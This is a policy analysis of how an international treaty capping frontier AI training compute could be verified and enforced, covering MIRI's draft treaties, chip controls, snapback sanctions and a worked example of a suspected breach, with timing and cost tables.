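Some of MIRI's default rules instead favor fewer restrictions when the council or agency does not act. The head of the technical body can tighten the training limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the US–China version, either country could let it lapse. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a reported training run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period.

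MIRI's notes on withdrawal describe a stronger option that neither draft adopts. Manufacturers would build locks into new AI chips, which would need continuing approval from several countries to keep working. If a country left the treaty, the others could stop renewing approval for its chips. As with snapback, the benefit would end unless others agreed to continue it. The penalty also wouldn't depend on a sanctions committee, which Russia and China were able to block after the Iran snapback.

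Under such a licensing system, the United States and China would each give a rival the power to shut down a large part of its economy. A false accusation or a hack of the system could do enormous damage. Licences that covered only the largest training clusters would be less dangerous and perhaps easier to accept.

### Objections to the proposals

The IAEA's record is an obvious objection to any treaty body modelled on it. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed non-compliance under the IAEA and other agreements on dual-use technology. The lessons they discussed for AI included robust verification and effective enforcement. MIRI's drafts respond to some of the IAEA's failures by setting a deadline for inspectors' access and giving inspectors a right to visit undeclared sites, where Iraq and Syria hid much of their work. But governments would still decide whether a state had broken the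 rules, the step at which the IAEA Board has lost the most time.

Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that the problem of verification makes enforcing limits on frontier AI fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on dual-use technology. To address this problem, MIRI's *Summary* proposes monitoring chips instead of software, because the chip supply depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

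That answer works only while dangerous training needs many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a 10^24 FLOP model with 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which reporting begins. The drafts therefore also ban research into more efficient training, and call for verifying the ban with interviews, embedded auditors and checks on where researchers work. Koonin's objection is much stronger against this ban, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it.

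Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American companies would more or less obey the rules because courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, published a version of the argument, which adds that China knows it is behind in developing the most capable models.

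The examples of German and Soviet cheating support strict verification better than they support having no treaty. Germany evaded the Versailles limits, partly by training pilots in the Soviet Union, but the Allies knew of many violations and withdrew their inspectors in 1927. The Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale under the BWC, which had no inspections, yet it destroyed its missiles under the INF Treaty with American inspectors present. A country that is behind also has a reason to want a freeze, since it stops the leader from pulling further ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead.

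*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country, though this depends largely on what each government believes would happen if it won the race to superintelligence. If both think superintelligence would be disastrous for whoever built it, each should hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and inspections can provide that trust. If either thinks it could control superintelligence and dominate its rival, it has a reason to cheat, and inspections would need to be backed by a serious penalty. American and Chinese leaders have not clearly shown which they believe.

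It is also doubtful that China could have an independent AI regulator. Both MIRI drafts have each country set up a domestic agency to punish banned research, and a Chinese agency would answer to the Communist Party. This may not matter much for training limits, because foreign inspectors would check the chips themselves. It matters more for the research ban. Scher and colleagues would let a researcher's own government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but few Chinese scientists would report a secret state project with an official in the room. The asylum clause could help those who managed to leave the country. Interviewing researchers privately abroad, and letting their families travel with them, would be a better safeguard.

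## A suspected breach of a compute limit taken through each mechanism

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, as the MIRI drafts would, and one party suspects another of an undeclared run above the cap. The run could be taking place at a declared data centre, alongside lawful work, or in an undeclared building. Whether anyone can stop it depends largely on how long the run takes.

### How long the run would take

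*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, rates Nvidia's H100 chip at 990 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, one chip performs 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second and would take about 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or 29,200 days, to reach 10^24 operations. Chips can share the work, so 10,000 of them would need about 2.9 days.

Scher and colleagues judge how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The costs below are scaled up from their 2025 price for 16 chips.

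| H100 chips | Time to reach the cap | Cost of the chips | Could others find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | $3.1 billion | Yes, they are hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | $310 million | Probably |
| 1,000 | 29 days | $31 million | Unclear |
| 100 | 292 days | $3.1 million | With difficulty |
| 16 | 5 years | $500,000 | With difficulty |

The real times could be shorter. Scher and colleagues give two years for 16 chips because they assume that the chips use a less precise number format, which doubles their maximum speed, and run at 50% of that maximum. On those assumptions, 1,000 chips would need 12 days. The drafts also cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, and a run of that size takes a tenth as long.

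The next table compares the run with the enforcement timetables. For each procedure, it shows the largest cluster whose run would still be below the cap when the procedure's time ran out. It assumes that each procedure begins when the run does, which favors the enforcers.

| Procedure | Time | Largest cluster still short of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Access under the MIRI drafts | 24 hours | About 29,000 chips |
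| Entry under the CWC | About 5 days | About 5,800 chips |
| Return of sanctions under snapback | 30 days | About 970 chips |
| Iran's exposure in 2002 to its first UN sanctions | 52 months | About 18 chips |

In practice the accuser would probably learn of the run late. If 1,000 chips had already been training for three weeks, the run would have eight days left. Inspectors using the CWC timetable could get in three days before it ended, but snapback would take effect three weeks after it ended. The UN's pace in the Iranian case would be far too slow for any run that used more than a small number of chips.

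A careful cheat would probably avoid the largest clusters because, although they finish fastest, intelligence services are likely to know about them. A few hundred chips in an ordinary building would take one to three months and be much harder to find. Inspectors would then have enough time but might not know where to go. A shorter deadline for access therefore helps most against large clusters, while an early tip is more useful against small ones.

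### Proof in a data centre that also does lawful work

At a declared site with 100,000 H100s serving ordinary customers, the forbidden training run would use about 1% of a month's computing capacity, or less than 0.1% of a year's if the operator spread it out. UNSCOM's inspectors could recognise a calutron on the back of a truck, but inspectors at this site couldn't tell by looking which chips were doing the illegal training.

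Power meters would not show whether a breach had occurred. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only on cooperative systems. Nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work. Even at 95% accuracy, it would misjudge about 500 jobs out of 10,000. Training is also legal below the cap, so inspectors would need to know how large each run was and whether several small runs were parts of one larger run.

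Accounting looks more promising. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the task into checking that declared work happened as declared and checking that nothing else happened. The operator would keep the code, the data and saved copies of each model at different stages of training. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. Sensors would estimate the total work the chips had done. If the declared jobs explained only 90% of it, the operator would have to account for the rest, much as Iraq had to account for its missing growth medium.

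The margin of error is a problem because sensors accurate to within 2% could miss a run that made up 1% of the month's work. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for larger projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speed assumed here, even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the cap. Baker and colleagues also warn that outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computation, and it is not clear that an agreement with a cap of 10^24 operations can.

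The treaty could make inspection easier by limiting how chips connect. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 methods, training requires much faster links between chips than running a finished model does. An operator could put most of a site's chips on slow links, and inspectors could concentrate on the rest. This would work until researchers found good ways to train over slow links, which is one reason the drafts would ban that research.

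At an undeclared site, inspectors would not have to prove what the chips had computed, because the MIRI drafts make it a breach to hold more than 16 H100s outside a declared facility. But a thousand H100s fit in about 125 servers, which a few lorries could carry away within five days, though the heavy wiring and cooling equipment would probably stay behind and be hard to explain.

### What a finding would rest on

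Possessing a powerful model would be weak evidence of a breach. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and anyone can download many of them. The suspect could say that the model predated the treaty, and inspectors would then have to show when it was trained. If the model could describe events after the treaty began, that would be suspicious, but the operator could have added that information with a smaller, lawful training run.

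Witnesses might be more useful. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centres. A single defector could expose a secret project of that size. A run just above 10^24 would probably need far fewer people, though, and the number is falling as AI takes over more of the engineering.

A finding is therefore more likely to rest on testimony, refusals and gaps in the accounts than on a captured model. The IAEA's rule on inability to verify would suit such a case. The MIRI drafts attach an immediate consequence to a similar rule by requiring operators to switch off chips that inspectors cannot adequately check.

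Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspectors could ask for an explanation, concentrate their checks on the suspect site, and then seek deeper access than the treaty normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that some or all of the suspect's clusters shut down during the investigation. The other parties could also impose a partial penalty, so that a state could not commit a long series of ambiguous breaches without consequence.

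The temporary shutdown suits AI best because it stops a run at a declared site before any vote on guilt. A board could then take seven weeks to decide, as the IAEA did over North Korea in 1993, without letting the suspect continue training there in the meantime. At $2 an hour for each H100, the rental price that Baker and colleagues assume, closing the example site would cost about $4.8 million a day. Governments might accept the risk of losing that money more readily if the treaty compensated operators who turned out to be innocent. However, a shutdown at the declared site would not affect a run somewhere else.

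If the suspect has already finished and copied the model, the finding can justify a penalty but cannot undo the breach. Daley calls detection at that stage "information, not a warning" and argues that chips should report on a run while it is under way.

### What could snap back

An AI treaty would have no earlier UN sanctions to restore, so it would need something else to suspend. The nearest equivalent is the American export controls on advanced AI chips. The United States introduced them in October 2022, tightened them a year later and extended them to chip-making equipment, as Ansari recounts. It could suspend them for China in return for a compute limit with inspections, and under the treaty they could return 30 days after a complaint unless the parties voted to continue the suspension. China would gain something it wants but could lose it again, which is roughly the bargain Iran accepted.

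This arrangement would constrain only China. Constraining the United States as well would require a penalty that China could impose, and restricting rare earth exports is the obvious candidate. China dominates their processing, and in late 2025 it suspended some of its new export controls on them for a year as part of a trade truce. The two governments could tie both sets of controls to the treaty, so that a complaint by either would threaten the supply of something the other needed.

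After snapback restored the controls, China would keep the chips it had bought during the suspension and would have no further duty to admit inspectors. The sellers could reduce this risk by delivering in stages, or by sending chips only to sites under continuous monitoring.

China would also have to believe that compliance would keep the controls suspended. The United States has changed them several times, partly for trade reasons, and can restore them under its own law without a treaty. A snapback clause would therefore give China more reason to comply if it also barred the United States from restoring the controls for reasons other than a breach. Without that bar, China would have the same doubts that weakened sanctions on Iraq and Iran.

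### Cutting off chips, tools and cloud access

Governments can also cut off supplies without a snapback clause or a UN vote. How quickly this hurts the target depends on what they cut off.

Cloud access is the fastest mechanism. If the suspected developer is renting chips abroad, the provider can stop the run within hours, and its billing records show how many chips the customer used and for how long. At the speed assumed here, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Ansari describes a scheme in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning well before that total. But a customer could rent 70,000 chip-hours from each of ten companies, so the providers would have to share their counts. This mechanism doesn't work against a state that owns its chips.

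A ban on new chips works too slowly to stop the run. A state with 10,000 H100s could do about 125 runs of this size a year without buying another chip. The ban would matter more as the chips wore out or fell behind newer ones, which usually takes a few years. The threat of a ban would therefore deter a government that plans to expand its AI industry much more than one that wants a single forbidden model.

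Restrictions on chip-making tools take the longest to hurt a state but are the hardest to overcome. ASML's monopoly is one bottleneck, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues would therefore control tools more strictly than chips. Parties could normally buy chips from one another, but the executive council would have to approve each sale of tools. This is meant to prevent a state from building up a chip industry inside the treaty and then leaving. China already makes some notable AI chips, and this penalty weakens as those chips improve.

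Ansari notes that the present controls cannot by themselves confirm how a buyer uses a chip, detect resale through a third country, or stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips. The treaty's system for tracing chips would have to fill these gaps, and a smuggler who defeated it would also escape the penalty.

Scher and colleagues mention two stronger options that they leave out of their draft agreement. The United States and China could build switches into their large clusters that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. They could also put important clusters in third countries that could seize them after a breach. A switch would act within minutes, even on chips that the suspect owned, but it would carry the same risk of abuse or hacking as shared chip licences. Neither country is likely to accept a switch on chips its military uses. Clusters abroad would be less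 dangerous, but a state would have little reason to put a secret run there.

### A suspect with a veto

These penalties would work best against a state that depends on others for its chips. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement could succeed without every country joining, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them, and cloud access. That is plausible when the suspect is one of most countries, but much less so when it is one of the two that the coalition depends on.

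If China were the suspect, its veto would block UN sanctions, but the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could cut off supplies themselves. China could retaliate against their trade and fall back on its own chipmakers.

A case against the United States would be harder. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the main foreign suppliers are in countries that rely on American protection. China could restrict rare earths, close its market to American companies or resume training without limits. The threat to resume training is the most believable because China could carry it out alone. Doing so would also end the treaty, much as the American withdrawal ended the INF Treaty. Before signing, China would have good reason to ask for a stronger way to respond.

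Daley proposes graded consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access. These suit a treaty between two powers because either could suspend market access without the other's consent, and the two could agree beforehand which breaches would trigger the suspension. The injured party could then respond with something stronger than a protest but short of withdrawal.

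*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft. If governments come to see advanced AI as irreplaceable, the threat of losing some trade may not restrain them.

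Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest reconsidering an international monopoly, which many scholars and officials favoured early in the nuclear age. If one international body did all advanced AI development, inspectors could monitor states less intrusively, though states would give up some sovereignty. But a superpower could also break the monopoly, and the other members would still have to work out how to punish it.

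Bargaining does not need a Council vote, and it led the Soviet Union to demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar. The United States could watch that demolition by satellite, but nobody could confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a model. A deal would therefore have to concentrate on future runs, for example by monitoring more of the suspect's chips.

Force looks even worse. To stop a run on 10,000 chips, an attacker would have to detect it, decide to strike and hit the right building, all within three days. The strike would also destroy computers that hospitals and businesses relied on, and the suspect might have nuclear weapons.

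### Copies that cannot be seized

The largest difference between a model and a weapon is that a model is easy to copy. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from). A model with 90 billion parameters trained on 1.85 trillion tokens would need 6 × (9 × 10^10) × (1.85 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24 operations. Stored at two bytes per parameter, it would take up 180 gigabytes, so a two-terabyte drive that cost about $90 in 2024 could hold eleven copies.

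Seizing Iran's highly enriched uranium would set its nuclear programme back by the time needed to make more, whereas seizing one copy of a model achieves nothing if the owner has another. The owner still needs chips to run an illegal model, so a coalition could limit how widely they deployed it. But the example model fits in the memory of three H100s, and monitoring begins only at 16 chips, so a small team could keep using it where no inspector had a right to look.

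### Inspections that reveal too much

Managed access lets a chemical plant keep inspectors away from an unrelated process, but in a data centre the same chips may train a commercial model, analyse intelligence and support military planning. Daley compares this to the problem of inspecting for biological weapons, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Inspectors checking a training run could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works.

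Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites rely more on automatic checks and admit foreign inspectors less freely. Governments would probably insist on this, but it would also make a military data centre the natural place to hide an illegal run.

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can deepen the fear of spying. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and each would receive data about the other's chips to check the declarations. One day's data might reveal little, but several months' data could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how often its equipment fails. An analyst could combine the data with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power records to estimate when the next model would be ready. The analyst could also re-examine the data with better AI in a few years.

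A government that expects this will hand over less data, which leaves the other government less sure that the first is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks make the inspected government more worried about spying, so it shares even less. A more capable monitoring system can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

Daley finds a precedent in the debate over nuclear test bans. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, but the method's usefulness depended on geology, construction and the other traces the test would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that cheating would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult and risky it was. Scientists could reduce the uncertainty but could not decide how much of it a government should accept.

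As a partial remedy, Daley proposes designing monitoring to show whether a state is complying and disclose as little else as possible. The inspected state could check what information had left the site. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile government. Daley also wants experts from both sides to jointly test ways of cheating before negotiators fix their positions, so that opponents can't present every theoretical trick as a fatal flaw.

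Some evidence suggests that fear of spying need not prevent a deal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the lead author of the RAND paper, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Nearly every state has also disclosed its nuclear energy sites. But satellites had probably already found most of the missile bases, so the two governments gave away less than it seems. Details of how a laboratory trains its models could be worth far more to a competitor.

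Daley's argument also assumes that both governments want warning of what the other is doing. A country that expected to gain a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to give the other that warning, however well the monitoring protected its secrets.

### A cap that weakens every year

The same 10^24 operations produce a better model each year, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1945. The 16 chips now need five years to train a model at the cap. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 68 days. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, which would cut the time to about eight days.

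Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own. An inspectorate that planned for gradual change might find that small, unmonitored clusters had become dangerous within months. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute longer, which uses no training operations.

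The treaty body could keep lowering the cap, but it would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues reject that as impractical and wrong, and rely on their research ban instead. If some research continued despite the ban, the cap would have to fall anyway or lose its purpose. Baker and colleagues conclude that probably no fixed limit can hold forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most capable models and gain time to prepare defences before others can build equally capable ones.

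### The case that inspectors could keep up

Supporters of AI limits reply that advanced chips are scarce and traceable, and that large clusters are hard to hide. The IAEA already manages a comparable task with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors who questioned staff and examined the hardware could make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide, and compares the attempt to taking off from an airport without the control tower noticing.

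That is convincing for large declared sites, especially if inspectors combine several methods. Baker and colleagues describe six: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the traffic between them, power sensors, interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence. If three of these each had only an even chance of catching a breach, and worked independently, a cheat would escape all three one time in eight. A small and loyal team could defeat both interviews and whistleblower schemes, so the real chance of escape would be higher, but a government that cheated would still be taking a considerable risk.

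The nuclear record also gives some support for starting with an imperfect system. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems that states have widely used, although weaker predecessors missed secret sites. States strengthened inspections after those failures, most notably the one in Iraq. This evidence is limited, because the strongest systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating and nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

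The technology is a bigger obstacle because, according to Ansari, the tools a treaty most needs are the least developed. H100s already count their own operations, but their owners can access the counters through the chip's internal software. A secure version would take between 18 months and four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make the supply harder to control. Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering, which is a more realistic goal.

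Outside sensors could arrive sooner because operators can add them to existing chips. But precise accounting might require a sensor for nearly every chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new equipment, so a treaty could begin with those.

Negotiators could also make enforcement easier by raising the cap to 10^26 FLOP, which would make every training run in the worked example take 100 times longer. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 292 days instead of three, so inspectors could arrive and snapback could take effect long before the run ended. A secret project would also need enough chips that it would be much easier to find. However, every party could then lawfully train models with 100 times as much computation as the MIRI drafts allow, which the drafts treat as far too dangerous.
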